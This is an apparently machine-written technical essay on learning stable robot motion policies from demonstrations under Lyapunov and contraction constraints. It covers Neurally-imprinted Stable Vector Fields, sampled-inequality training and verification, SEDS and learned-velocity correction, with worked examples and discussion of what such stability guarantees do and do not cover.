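# Lyapunov-constrained learning from demonstrations and the case for provably bounded AI behaviour

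## Stability, demonstrations and what a guarantee covers

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it what to do. A person guides the robot's arm through a movement by hand, steers it remotely, or performs the task while the robot's sensors record. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (Hu, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2024) surveys 213 papers on policies that take the form of differential equations. Mathematicians have had tools for proving properties of differential equations since the 1890s, and some of those tools also work on equations that a neural network has learned.

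Stability proofs matter because a robot can end up in a position that no demonstration visited, for example when someone bumps its arm or the cup it is reaching for moves. For some learned policies, there is a proof that the motion still reaches its target from there. *Neurally Imprinted Stable Vector Fields* (Lemme, Neumann and colleagues, 2013) was an early paper on training a neural network to have this property. Whether similar guarantees could bound the behaviour of other learned agents depends a good deal on what the proof covers.

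### Fitting a velocity to each state

The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, for instance the position of its hand or the angles of its joints. A demonstration is a sequence of states, with the velocity at each. Learning is then a kind of curve fitting. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, write it as a search for the function f that minimises the average, over all recorded points, of

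‖ẋ − f(x)‖²

where x is a recorded state, ẋ is the demonstrator's velocity there, and f(x) is the velocity that the policy would produce.

The result is a vector field, a function that assigns a velocity to every state, including states with no demonstration data. To generate a motion, the robot's computer looks up the velocity at the current state, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats from the new state. The policy and its environment form a closed loop because each output changes the next input.

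In this scheme the velocity depends only on the state, not on time, so if someone holds the arm for ten seconds and lets go, it carries on from where it is. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, point out a limitation of this approach. Two paths can never cross, because the state at the crossing point would need two velocities. To draw a figure of eight, which crosses itself, a robot therefore needs its current velocity as part of the state as well.

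The demonstrations usually cover very little of the space. *Neural Learning of Vector Fields for Encoding Stable Dynamical Systems*, by Lemme, Neumann and colleagues, describes a test in which the data were three S-shaped pen strokes of 250 points each, while the motion had to work across a region measuring 34 by 54 centimetres. Everywhere in that region except along the three strokes, the field depends on how the network generalises.

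Small mistakes in what the policy fills in can grow. If its velocity is slightly wrong at one point on the demonstrated path, the next state lies slightly off the path, where there are fewer recordings. The next velocity is then likely to be worse, and the state after that lies further off. This drift is usually called compounding error, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) traces it step by step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines the problem as the gap between the policy's error on states from the demonstrations and its error when it runs by itself. The second error can be larger by a factor that grows with the length of the task, so a good score on the recorded data is a poor guide to where the robot ends up.

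Khansari-Zadeh and Billard compared five learners on a single movement in the plane, using three demonstrations. The target should be the only equilibrium, meaning the only state where the velocity is zero and the motion stops. With Gaussian mixture regression, motions near the demonstrations stopped at a false equilibrium just beside the target, and motions from elsewhere stopped far away or diverged. Locally weighted regression produced zero velocity everywhere outside a certain boundary, so the arm would halt on crossing it. Gaussian process regression reached the target, but only from a narrow band around the data. The pair's own earlier method was dependable only close to the demonstrations. The fifth method, which restricted the fit to ensure stability, brought every motion to the target.

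These learners date from 2011, and newer ones do better in practice, but good results don't prove that a learner's motions will converge. The motions of *KoopMotion* (2025) converge in experiments because its training objective includes extra terms that encourage convergence, but the paper states that it has no guarantee of this.

### Lyapunov's four conditions

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if motions that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the motion converges to the equilibrium. Stability is global if this region is the whole state space and local if it is only part of it. Because that part may be small, a claim of local stability is of little use without the size of the region.

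Simulation cannot settle the matter, because there are infinitely many starting states. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in 1892. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, and since nothing restores the energy, the ball must come to rest at the bottom. Lyapunov saw that the quantity need not be physical energy. Any function L of the state will do if, for a target x*,

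- L(x*) = 0
- L(x) > 0 at every other state
- dL/dt = 0 at x*
- dL/dt < 0 at every other state

Here dL/dt is the rate at which L changes as the state moves along the vector field. A function that meets all four conditions is a Lyapunov function. If a function has the right shape but nobody has yet shown that it decreases as the state moves, it is only a Lyapunov candidate.

Checking the last condition does not require solving the differential equation. By the chain rule, dL/dt is the dot product of the gradient of L and the velocity, so it is negative wherever the velocity makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of steepest descent on L. The method suits learned policies because it turns a statement about the whole future of a motion into a test on the network's output at each state.

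If dL/dt is allowed to be zero away from the target, the conditions show only that motions starting close to the target stay close, and they may never reach it. The conditions must also hold over a region that is positively invariant (many papers write "forward invariant"), meaning that no motion starting inside ever leaves. If L falls everywhere inside a box but some motion leaves through the side, the argument fails because nothing is known about L outside the box. One remedy is to use a set of the form "all states where L is at most c" that fits entirely inside the box. Since L only falls, no motion can leave this set. For a claim about the whole space, L must also grow without limit far from the target.

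### A case on a line

The simplest example has one dimension. Let the state x be the position of a hand on a rail, with the target at 0, and let the velocity be

dx/dt = −x

The function L = x²/2 is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change is x times dx/dt, or −x², which is zero at the target and negative elsewhere. All four conditions hold on the entire line, so the target is globally asymptotically stable. The position shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, so a hand that starts at 1 is within 0.01 of the target after about 4.6 units of time.

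Now let a demonstrator show the movement several times, always coming from the left, and always faster than −x would have it. A learner adds a term to match:

dx/dt = −x + 2.5x²/(1 + x²)

Suppose this fits the recordings perfectly where x is negative. At x = −0.5, for instance, the hand moves right at speed 1 instead of 0.5, just as the demonstrator did. But the new term is also positive on the right side, where it pushes the hand away from the target. The velocity is zero at x = 0.5 and x = 2. A hand released at 1 moves outward and comes to rest at 2, and a hand released at 3 or 10 moves inward to the same point. The true target's region of attraction has shrunk to the states below 0.5.

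The data contain no sign of this. A term that matched the added term on the left and was zero on the right would have fitted the data equally well without creating a false equilibrium. The learned system does violate Lyapunov's last condition, because at x = 1 the rate of change of L is −1 + 1.25, which is positive. To rule out the problem, the learner has to keep the added term smaller than x at every positive x and greater than x at every negative x, including where there were no demonstrations. The stable learners differ mainly in how they impose such a requirement and in how sure one can be that it holds between the points where they checked it.

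### Contraction

A related property, contraction, concerns whether motions approach each other rather than a target. A system contracts if any two of its motions converge at an exponential rate. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the example dx/dt = −x + eᵗ, in which the gap between any two motions shrinks as e⁻ᵗ but every motion grows without bound. This can happen only because the velocity depends on time as well as on the state. When the velocity depends on the state alone, every motion of a contracting system converges to an equilibrium.

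Contraction is useful for learning because it limits the effect of errors. If the system contracts at rate α, and a disturbance never changes the velocity by more than d, then the disturbed motion ends up within about d/α of the undisturbed one, times a constant that depends on how one measures distance. For dx/dt = −x the rate is 1, so a velocity error of at most 0.1 leaves the hand within 0.1 of where it should be. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the learning error as such a disturbance. The recordings alone cannot establish the limit d, because it has to hold at every state the motion may visit, including those without data.

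### Four meanings of bounded behaviour

A reader could take "provably bounded" robot behaviour to mean any of four different claims: that the robot will reach its target, stay in some region, keep close to what the demonstrator would have done, or do no harm.

Asymptotic stability guarantees that motions starting inside the region of attraction converge to the target. The target can be more than a single point, and *Multi-CONDOR* (2026) aims to learn motions that end at one of several goals or on a closed curve. However, the proof covers the vector field and not the arm's motors, weight and friction. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume a low-level controller that turns the desired velocities into motor commands and keeps the arm's response within limits. If that controller fails, the arm may miss the target even though the theorem still holds.

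Staying in a region is positive invariance. It can hold without any convergence, as when a hand circles forever inside a box.

Closeness to the demonstrator is harder to define. Away from the data there is no record of what the demonstrator would have done, and a hand that returns straight to the target satisfies Lyapunov's conditions as well as one that first rejoins the demonstrated curve. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) defines safety and stability exactly, but describes imitation of the demonstrations as a "somewhat loose" requirement. Convergence can even make imitation worse. In *KoopMotion*, the training term that draws motions together also collapses them onto one path, which removes the variation between demonstrations.

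Mathematically, avoiding harm is a case of staying within a region. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) borrows a distinction from computer science between liveness, which means that good things eventually happen, and safety, which means that bad things do not. It counts asymptotic stability as liveness and invariance, which means never leaving a given set, as safety. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) also equates safety with the invariance of a set. But somebody has to define the region so that everything harmful lies outside it, and the proof covers only the harms that person excluded.

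A robot arm can reach its target, stay within a fixed region and copy a demonstration faithfully, yet still spill a glass of water. In this example, the target is at the origin on a kitchen table. The hand starts 40 centimetres to its right and moves straight towards it at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If L is half the squared distance, all four of Lyapunov's conditions hold everywhere. A glass of water with a radius of 5 centimetres stands halfway along the path. The hand meets the glass when L is 312.5 and would come out on the far side when L is 112.5. L falls the whole time, so the collision doesn't affect the proof. The hand also stays within 40 centimetres of the target throughout. If the person who taught the movement did so on an empty table, the path matches the demonstration too.

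The hand will hit the glass from any starting point behind it, however far away, within a wedge of about 14.5 degrees on either side of the line. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, point out that a state can be free of collision now and still lie on a path that ends in one. They also note that when engineers correct the motion locally, by bending the velocities near an obstacle, a hand that approaches head-on may stop in front of it at a new false equilibrium. The correction protects the glass but removes the guarantee that the hand will reach the target. Binny and colleagues therefore train two certificates along with the policy: a Lyapunov function for the target and a barrier function to show that the motion never enters a forbidden set.

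All of this assumes that someone can write down the state, the target and the forbidden set. That is fairly easy for a hand moving through two or three dimensions. It is much less clear how to do it for a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, or for an agent that works by writing text and has no obvious distance to a goal. Simchowitz and colleagues note that even compounding error behaves differently when an agent chooses words or chess moves instead of continuous movements. The question is therefore which of the four properties (reaching the target, staying in a region, keeping close to the demonstrator, avoiding harm) anyone can guarantee outside the data, and for which kinds of agent.

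## Neurally-imprinted Stable Vector Fields: method, proof and tests

Neurally-imprinted Stable Vector Fields (NIVF) is a method for training a neural network on a few demonstrated movements so that motion from anywhere in a chosen workspace ends at the target. It aims at two of the four kinds of bounded behaviour, reaching the target and staying in a region. Lemme and three colleagues at Bielefeld University presented it in Bruges in April 2013 and won a best paper award. Newer methods give stronger guarantees, so NIVF matters now mainly as an early case of a neural network trained under Lyapunov's conditions. It is also simple enough that one can see the exact limits of its guarantee.

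### One trainable layer

The input to the network is the state x, for instance the position of a pen on a tablet, and the output is a velocity. Between them sits one hidden layer, in which neuron j computes

hⱼ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)))

This is a smooth step from 0 to 1 across the state space. The vector wⱼ sets the direction and steepness of the step, and the number bⱼ sets its position. The velocity in direction i is a weighted sum of all the steps:

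vᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ(x)

Every wⱼ and bⱼ is drawn at random before training and then stays fixed. Training sets only the output weights W. With 100 hidden neurons and motion in a plane, W has 200 entries.

Engineers call a network of this type an extreme learning machine. *Reliability of Extreme Learning Machines* (Neumann, 2013), a doctoral thesis from the same group, quotes a theorem that such a network can fit its training points as closely as one likes, with probability one, even though half of it is left random. It needs at most as many hidden neurons as there are training points. Training is very fast. Without a stability requirement, it is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and a single matrix formula gives the solution.

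For NIVF, the main advantage lies elsewhere. Lyapunov's last condition requires dL/dt < 0, and for this network

dL/dt = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ(x)

At any state x, the slopes ∂L/∂xᵢ and the neuron outputs hⱼ(x) can be computed in advance. The only unknowns are the weights W, and the condition is linear in them. This holds for every choice of L, because L affects only the numbers that multiply the weights. If training also adjusted the wⱼ, unknowns would appear inside the exponential, and the condition would no longer be linear.

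For example, let the target be the origin, let L be half the squared distance to it, and take the state u one decimetre to the right of the target. The gradient of L at u is (1, 0), so the condition becomes

W₁₁h₁(u) + W₁₂h₂(u) + … + W₁,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(u) < 0

The left side is the horizontal velocity at u, so the inequality requires the pen to move at least slightly to the left there. It does not constrain the pen's vertical velocity.

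### Inequalities at sampled points

Lemme and colleagues choose a set U of states in the workspace and write one such inequality for each. They then look for the weights that minimise

‖W H − V‖² + ε‖W‖²

subject to dL/dt < 0 at every state in U. Here V holds the recorded velocities, H holds the hidden neurons' outputs at the recorded states, and ε sets the strength of the penalty on large weights (the regularisation). Stronger regularisation gives a smoother vector field and a looser fit. A problem with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear inequalities to obey is a quadratic program. This one is convex, so a solver can find the best weights that satisfy the inequalities without getting stuck at an inferior solution.

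The states in U need no demonstration data, since each inequality follows from L alone. This is how the method influences behaviour outside the training distribution. At a state with no recorded velocity, the inequality rules out half of the possible directions, and the smoothness of the network determines which of the remaining directions the motion takes.

In the 2013 version, U consisted of 2,500 states drawn at random from the workspace. In a longer paper of 2014, Lemme and colleagues replaced this with a loop that adds inequalities only where the network needs them:

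1. Train the network on the demonstrations with no inequalities.
2. Draw 1,000 random states in the workspace and compute dL/dt at each.
3. If dL/dt is negative at all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise add the state with the largest dL/dt to U, train again, and go back to step 2.

The loop places most of its inequalities in the regions where the unconstrained network goes wrong. It needed about 52 inequalities on average for a test movement with weak regularisation.

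These inequalities don't stop a motion from leaving the workspace. The 2014 paper therefore adds a constraint on the border of the workspace, which is a rectangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. If n(x) is the arrow of length one that points straight out of the workspace at a border state x, the constraint is

n(x) · v(x) ≤ 0

so the velocity may point inwards or along the border but never outwards. This too is linear in W, and the same loop handles it: each round draws random border states as well and adds the worst offender. If the inequality holds along the entire border, the workspace is positively invariant and Lyapunov's argument covers all of it, corners included.

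Neumann's thesis contains a separate test of the border constraint on a simulated Puma 560 industrial arm. The network had to move three joints towards angles that put the hand at a requested position, and store four different solutions for each position. The workspace was the range of permitted joint angles. As the loop added border inequalities, fewer of 10,000 random border states had an outward velocity, and the four solutions stayed as accurate as before.

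### Which function should fall

We have taken L as given so far, but the choice matters a good deal for accuracy. The simplest candidate, the squared distance to the target, forces every motion to come closer to the target at every moment, which human movements often don't do. Someone writing a hooked letter may first move away from where the pen will stop, and a network that satisfies the inequalities for this L cannot copy that part of the stroke.

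Lemme and colleagues measure the conflict between a candidate and the recordings by

M(L) = average over the recorded states of max(0, ∇L(x) · v)

where v is the recorded velocity. The product ∇L(x) · v is the rate at which L would change if the pen moved exactly as the demonstrator did. Recordings along which L falls contribute nothing, and those along which it rises contribute the rate of rise. If M is zero, no recorded velocity breaks the condition. If M is large, the inequalities and the data contradict each other, and the inequalities win.

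The original method reduces M by fitting the shape of a quadratic candidate,

L(x) = ½ (x − x*)ᵀ P (x − x*)

with P a symmetric matrix. The level curves of this function are ellipses around the target x*, and a numerical search over P picks the ellipse with the smallest M. The search keeps the eigenvalues of P between 0.1 and 1. Without a lower limit, it could make M as small as it liked by shrinking P towards zero, which would resolve no conflict with the data. The limits also mean that the long axis of the ellipse can be at most about 3.2 times the short one, so a strongly bent movement remains out of reach.

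A more flexible candidate came later in the same year from Neumann, Lemme and Steil (2013), in *Neural Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems based on Data-Driven Lyapunov Candidates*. They train a second extreme learning machine whose single output is L itself. Its training objective is to make the direction of steepest descent match the demonstrations, that is, to minimise the average of ‖−∇L(x) − v‖². With the target at the origin, L must also satisfy

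- L = 0 and ∇L = 0 at the target
- L > 0 everywhere else
- x · ∇L(x) > 0 everywhere else

The last condition requires L to increase along every straight line away from the target, so L has no other local minimum where a motion could settle. Within this constraint, the level curves of L can bend to follow the demonstrated path. Once L is fixed, the network that generates the motion is trained with the same quadratic program as before.

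The extra flexibility makes the proof harder. If a quadratic candidate has positive eigenvalues, algebra shows that it satisfies Lyapunov's conditions on the shape of L at every state. For the learned candidate, the inequalities on its shape hold only at sampled states, like those on the motion. A full proof therefore requires checking both networks.

### What holds between the samples

The quadratic program guarantees its inequalities only at the states in U. In the group's own paper *Reliable Integration of Continuous Constraints into Extreme Learning Machines*, Neumann, Rolf and Steil (2013) write that "no finite number of discrete samples" can establish a constraint over a continuous region without further verification. Lemme and colleagues (2014) add that without such verification, stability holds only with a certain probability, which depends on the loop's stopping criterion.

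Suppose dL/dt is positive on a patch covering 0.1% of the workspace. A round of 1,000 random states misses the patch entirely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the loop then stops. In the 34 by 54 centimetre workspace of the 2014 paper, the patch would cover about 1.8 square centimetres, large enough to contain a false equilibrium. With 100,000 states per round, the number that Neumann, Lemme and Steil used, a patch with the same chance of being missed would cover about 2 square millimetres, and no finite number of samples would reduce that area to zero.

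In one experiment in the 2014 paper, Lemme and colleagues sampled only one half of the workspace and dropped the border constraint. The inequalities carried over unevenly to the unsampled half. In part of it, far from any data, the motions still behaved well. Closer to the demonstrations, a spiral that pushed motions outwards remained, because the nearby recordings biased the network towards it. The group presents this as an advantage, since an engineer can impose different constraints in different places. For anyone relying on the guarantee, it also means that good behaviour in one unsampled place is no evidence of good behaviour in another.

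Neumann, Rolf and Steil close the gap with a check that runs after training. Write the constraint as C(u) ≤ 0 for every state u in a box. At the centre of the box, the computer replaces C by its second-order Taylor polynomial T, a quadratic function with the same value, slope and curvature there. T is only an approximation, but its error has a computable upper limit r. Each hidden neuron depends on the state through a single number, wⱼ · u, whose smallest and largest values in the box occur at the corners. From this range, the output weights and the known derivatives of the step function, the computer can calculate how far C could possibly stray from T. It then compares the extremes of T in the box with r:

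- If the maximum of T is below −r, then C is negative everywhere in the box, and the constraint holds there.
- If the minimum of T is above r, then C is positive everywhere in the box, and the constraint fails.
- In any other case the result is undecided. The computer cuts the box in two across its longest side and repeats the procedure on each half.

Splitting helps because r shrinks with the cube of the box's width, so halving every side makes r at least eight times smaller. If every box ends in the favourable case, the constraint holds at every state in the region. If a box fails, the loop takes new samples from it and trains again. A user can also allow a small tolerance, in which case the check proves that C never exceeds it.

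Their worked example is a function of two variables with four peaks, rather than a movement. The network has to learn it from 500 noisy points while keeping its output at or below 0.4. Without the constraint, the network far exceeds this limit. Training and checking alternate for 12 rounds, each adding three inequalities, until the check passes with 36 sampled points. The tolerance is 0.01, so the output provably stays below 0.41 on the whole square. The boxes are smaller where the output is closer to the limit. The fit unavoidably worsens because the true function breaks the constraint, and the error on test points rises from 0.090 to 0.160.

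The group also applied the check to a real machine, the Bionic Handling Assistant, which is a pneumatic arm shaped like an elephant's trunk. They trained a network to convert the desired lengths of three air chambers into pressures. The constraint was that asking for a longer chamber must always raise its pressure, because otherwise the control loop could amplify errors. They kept only networks for which the algorithm finished successfully. In Neumann's thesis, the arm with this network ran through five postures in 6.2 seconds, compared with 38.6 seconds with a conventional feedback controller alone. The proof covers a three-dimensional region, and the group expects the procedure to become impractical in very high dimensions.

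Applying the check to Lyapunov's condition requires an additional term in the bound. The formula for r assumes that the network's outputs are multiplied by constants, but in dL/dt they are multiplied by the slopes of L, which change from state to state. The term is easy to work out for a quadratic L, because its slopes are linear in x.

The box containing the target can never pass with zero tolerance, however often the computer splits it, because dL/dt is zero at the target and T can therefore be no lower than −r there. The practical solution is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and prove that L falls everywhere else in the workspace. Together with the border constraint, this shows that every motion gets close to the target. Proving exact convergence requires a separate argument about the neighbourhood.

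Lemme and colleagues describe the check as computationally demanding and advise using it only where an application requires it. Their results on movements rely on sampling, so those networks are known only to satisfy the inequalities at a finite number of states and to have behaved well in simulation. A proof would require running the check.

### Steps instead of continuous motion

Even a complete check would prove something about a differential equation, whereas the robot's computer moves in steps. At each step it calculates

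new x = x + Δt · v(x)

and in the group's tests the step Δt is 0.1. The difference can be decisive. Take dx/dt = −kx, which converges to 0 for every positive k, with L = x²/2 as a Lyapunov function. A single step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1k. The result shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so k must be below 20. At k = 25 the factor is −1.5, and a hand that starts at 1 jumps to −1.5, then to 2.25, then to −3.375. Lyapunov's conditions hold perfectly while the hand swings further and further out.

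Motions that curve can fail at much lower speeds. For example, the velocity (−x − cy, cx − y) makes the hand spiral in towards the origin, and half the squared distance to the origin falls at the same rate for any c. With steps of 0.1, however, the hand spirals outwards when c exceeds about 4.4, because each step follows a straight line and overshoots the curve.

The inequalities in NIVF put no upper limit on speed, so they don't exclude such cases. Demonstrations at moderate speed and a penalty on large weights make them less likely. A direct remedy would be to require that L fall over a whole step. For half the squared distance to the origin, the change in L over one step is

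Δt (x · v) + ½ Δt² ‖v‖²

NIVF already constrains the first term. The second is always positive, grows with the square of the speed, and vanishes only in the limit of very small steps. Including it makes the constraint quadratic in W, so the problem is no longer the simple quadratic program that made the method attractive, though it remains convex.

### Tests on one handwritten shape

The main test uses three S-shaped pen strokes from the LASA data set, a benchmark of human handwriting motions. Lemme and colleagues trained networks of 100 hidden neurons with and without the inequalities, at four strengths of regularisation, using ten random initialisations for each. They ran each network from 100 random starting states in the workspace, for up to 1,000 steps each time. The error in the table is the root mean square difference between the recorded velocities and the network's. The number of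 inequalities includes those on the border.

| Regularisation ε | Converged, unconstrained | Error, unconstrained | Converged, constrained | Error, constrained | Inequalities | Training time, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 69% | .208 | 100% | .263 | 100 | 639 s |
| 10⁻⁶ | 81% | .218 | 100% | .283 | 59 | 249 s |
| 10⁻⁴ | 92% | .235 | 100% | .313 | 36 | 139 s |
| 10⁻² | 97% | .304 | 100% | .377 | 22 | 59 s |

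Training without inequalities took about 0.2 seconds in every case.

At equal regularisation, the constrained networks fit the demonstrations about a quarter to a third worse. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because an engineer without the inequalities would need stronger regularisation to achieve stability. The most stable unconstrained networks had an error of .304, and 3% of their motions still failed to converge, whereas the constrained networks with the weakest regularisation had an error of .263 and all their motions converged. For this shape, the inequalities gave both a better fit and more reliable convergence, but required about ten minutes of computing.

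A motion counted as converged if it ended less than one unit from the target. In the 2014 paper a unit is a decimetre, which is a generous margin in a workspace 34 centimetres wide. Among the motions that counted as converged, those of the unconstrained networks ended an average of about 4 centimetres from the target, which fits the group's observation that many of them settled at a false equilibrium beside it. Those of the constrained networks ended an average of 2 to 6 millimetres away. A stricter threshold would therefore have widened the gap in convergence rates between the two kinds of network.

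Even motions that end 2 to 6 millimetres from the target may not be converging to it. After 1,000 steps, a converging motion should be very near the target unless it moves extremely slowly at the end. More likely, the networks' equilibrium lies slightly off the target, in the small neighbourhood where the sampled inequalities constrain the networks least. An error of this size hardly matters for a pen stroke, but it would matter for a robot that has to insert a pin into a hole.

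It is also not entirely clear which set-up produced the figures. The 2013 paper, the 2014 paper and Neumann's thesis report the same averages, but they give different workspace dimensions, and the 2013 paper describes a different way of choosing the sampled states.

### Twenty shapes and a humanoid robot

Neumann, Lemme and Steil extended the comparison to 20 shapes from the LASA data set and added the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard used in 2011 to make every motion reach the target. SEDS builds the vector field from Gaussian functions and restricts their parameters so that the squared distance to the target falls at every state. The trajectory error below is the average distance between the reproduced path and the nearest recorded point, divided by the mean length of the demonstrations.

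| Method | Conflict M, all shapes | Trajectory error, all shapes | Trajectory error, J-2-shape | Training time, all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDS | .0582 | .0169 | .0338 | 23 s |
| NIVF, squared distance | .0582 | .0218 | .0298 | 14 s |
| NIVF, fitted quadratic | .0180 | .0177 | .0241 | 16 s |
| NIVF, learned candidate | .0001 | .0145 | .0079 | 52 s |

Using a neural network did not by itself improve accuracy. NIVF was 29% less accurate than SEDS with the squared distance as L, about level with the fitted quadratic, and 14% more accurate on average with the learned candidate. Most of the benefit from the learned candidate came on difficult shapes such as the J-2-shape, a strongly curved stroke that begins by moving away from the target, where it cut the error to less than a quarter of SEDS's. On the easy A-shape, which hardly conflicts with any candidate, the fitted quadratic did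 best, with an error of .0053 against .0066 for the learned candidate and .0168 for SEDS.

A Lyapunov candidate that fits the data also makes stability easier to impose. In Neumann's thesis, the J-2-shape needed an average of 215 sampled inequalities with the fitted quadratic and 78 with the learned candidate. When the data and the inequalities conflict, the network keeps violating the condition in new places, so the sampling loop has to repeat more times.

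The comparison is limited because SEDS ran with five Gaussian functions and the networks with 100 neurons, and the paper doesn't show whether a larger SEDS model would have performed as well. The errors also describe only paths that follow the demonstrations, so they don't measure how natural the motions look elsewhere. Most importantly, the methods differ in what they guarantee. "Neurally-imprinted Stable Vector Fields" concedes that SEDS is stable by construction over the whole space, while its own method needs a separate, computationally demanding check for a limited region. The loop in this paper also has no border constraint, so even a successful check would cover only the motions that stay inside that region.

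Both papers end with tests on the humanoid robot iCub, whose hand moves in three dimensions. Lemme and colleagues guided its left arm through a half circle five times. Motions learned without the inequalities began close to the demonstrations and then became unstable, while those learned with the inequalities reached the target. Neumann, Lemme and Steil chose a harder movement, in which the right hand goes around a small tower on a table, touches its top and comes down on the other side. They demonstrated it three times. Motions learned with the squared distance as the Lyapunov candidate could not reproduce this path, those learned with the fitted quadratic came closer, and those learned with the learned candidate matched it well. They then computed motions from 75 random starting points, and these reached the target even from far away.

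As with the glass of water on the kitchen table, the guarantee does not rule out a collision with the tower. The demonstrator led the hand around the tower, but no inequality in the program represents it. The paper reports on convergence and accuracy but does not report on collisions.

### What came after

Salehi (2021), in *Dynamical system learning using extreme learning machines*, points out that NIVF and related methods make the motion stable but include no safety requirement. Salehi keeps the extreme learning machine and adds barrier-function constraints to its training, so the learned motion must also avoid forbidden states.

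Neumann and Steil, who also worked on the original paper, later addressed the gap between samples differently. Their 2015 paper, *Learning Robot Motions with Stable Dynamical Systems under Diffeomorphic Transformations*, uses a Lyapunov candidate to build a smooth, invertible deformation of space, instead of imposing inequalities on the network that generates the motion. The deformation turns the candidate's bent level curves into circles and makes the demonstrations simple enough for SEDS to learn well. The inverse deformation then maps the learned motion back to the original space. A motion reaches the target in one space exactly when it does so in the other, so the SEDS guarantee still holds. Stability therefore no longer depends on where the motion samples lie, provided that the deformation is invertible. The group's published code, *tau-SEDS, NIVF, and NILC Approaches*, includes this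 method alongside NIVF and the learned candidate.

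## Proofs by design: networks that are stable at every state

A guarantee by design comes from the form of a network, so it holds for every setting of the weights. Training can change the network's accuracy but cannot make it unstable, and there are no gaps between samples to check, which was the weak point of NIVF. Researchers have built stable motion learners of this kind in four main ways: by restricting the parameters of a mixture, correcting each velocity, bending space, or building contraction into the derivatives. The proofs are short, and they show how each guarantee limits accuracy and what it assumes about the robot.

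### Averaging velocities that all lead inwards

SEDS, the 2011 method of Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, computes the velocity as

f(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x) Aₖ(x − x*)

Each matrix Aₖ defines a linear motion around the target x*. The weights hₖ(x) come from Gaussian bumps placed along the demonstrations. They are positive at every state and sum to 1, so the hand mostly follows one bump's matrix near that bump and a blend of matrices between bumps. The one restriction on the matrices is that zᵀAₖz must be negative for every nonzero vector z.

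To see why this is enough, let z = x − x* and let L be half the squared distance to the target. Then

dL/dt = zᵀf(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x) zᵀAₖz

Every term is a positive weight times a negative number, so the sum is negative at every state except the target, even far from the data. The demonstrations influence the weights and the matrices, but each velocity in the blend brings the hand closer to the target, so the blend does too.

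The restriction allows strongly curved motion, such as a tight spiral into the target. Fitting is harder than in NIVF because the constraints are nonlinear in the parameters, as Khansari-Zadeh and Billard explain in *Imitation Learning of Globally Stable Non-Linear Point-to-Point Robot Motions*. The optimiser may therefore stop at a suboptimal fit, but any fit that obeys the constraints is stable.

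As in NIVF, relying on the squared distance reduces accuracy when a demonstration moves away from the target. Suppose someone leads the hand from (1, 0) to a target at (0, 0) along the arch x₂ = 4x₁(1 − x₁). The distance to the target starts at 1, dips to 0.97, rises to 1.13 and then falls to zero. Under SEDS the distance can never rise, so a motion starting at the same point misses the farthest point of the arch by at least 0.13, no matter how many Gaussians SEDS uses. *Learning a Stable Dynamic System with a Lyapunov Energy Function for Demonstratives* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) also names the quadratic Lyapunov function as a limit on the accuracy of SEDS.

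A different L can remove the conflict. If L weights height less than half as much as width, as in L = ½(x₁² + 0.4x₂²), it decreases along the whole arch. The level sets of this L are ellipses of the kind NIVF fits to its data. More complicated movements need a more flexible L.

### Correcting a proposed velocity

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, let an ordinary network propose a velocity v̂ and then change it as little as possible so that a learned function L falls. They require

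∇L · v ≤ −αL

where α is a positive number that sets how fast L must fall.

At a given state, the velocities that meet this requirement fill one side of a flat boundary. If v̂ is on that side, it stays as it is. If not, the nearest permitted velocity lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of the gradient. So v = v̂ − λ∇L for some number λ. On the boundary the requirement holds with an equals sign, which gives

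∇L · v̂ − λ‖∇L‖² = −αL

and therefore λ = (∇L · v̂ + αL) / ‖∇L‖². A single formula covers both cases:

v = v̂ − ∇L · max(0, ∇L · v̂ + αL) / ‖∇L‖²

For example, let the target be the origin, L = ½‖x‖² and α = 0.1, and put the hand at x = (1, 2). There L is 2.5 and ∇L is (1, 2). Suppose the network proposes the velocity (1, −0.2). This would raise L at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, whereas the requirement is a rate of −0.25 or lower. So λ = (0.6 + 0.25)/5 = 0.17, and the corrected velocity is

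(1, −0.2) − 0.17 · (1, 2) = (0.83, −0.54)

which lowers L at a rate of exactly 0.25. The part of the proposal at right angles to the gradient stays the same, so the hand keeps as much of the sideways motion as the network wanted. Since the correction applies at every state, L shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) from any starting point. In this example the distance to the target halves at least every 14 units of time.

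The formula divides by the squared slope of L, so L can be flat only at the target. Manek and Kolter ensure this with an input-convex network. Its layers combine earlier outputs using only positive weights and pass them through convex functions that never decrease, which keeps the output convex. They shift the result to be zero at the target and add a small multiple of ‖x‖². A convex function with its lowest point at the target rises along every straight line away from it. Neumann, Lemme and Steil wanted the same property for their learned candidate but could impose it only at sampled states.

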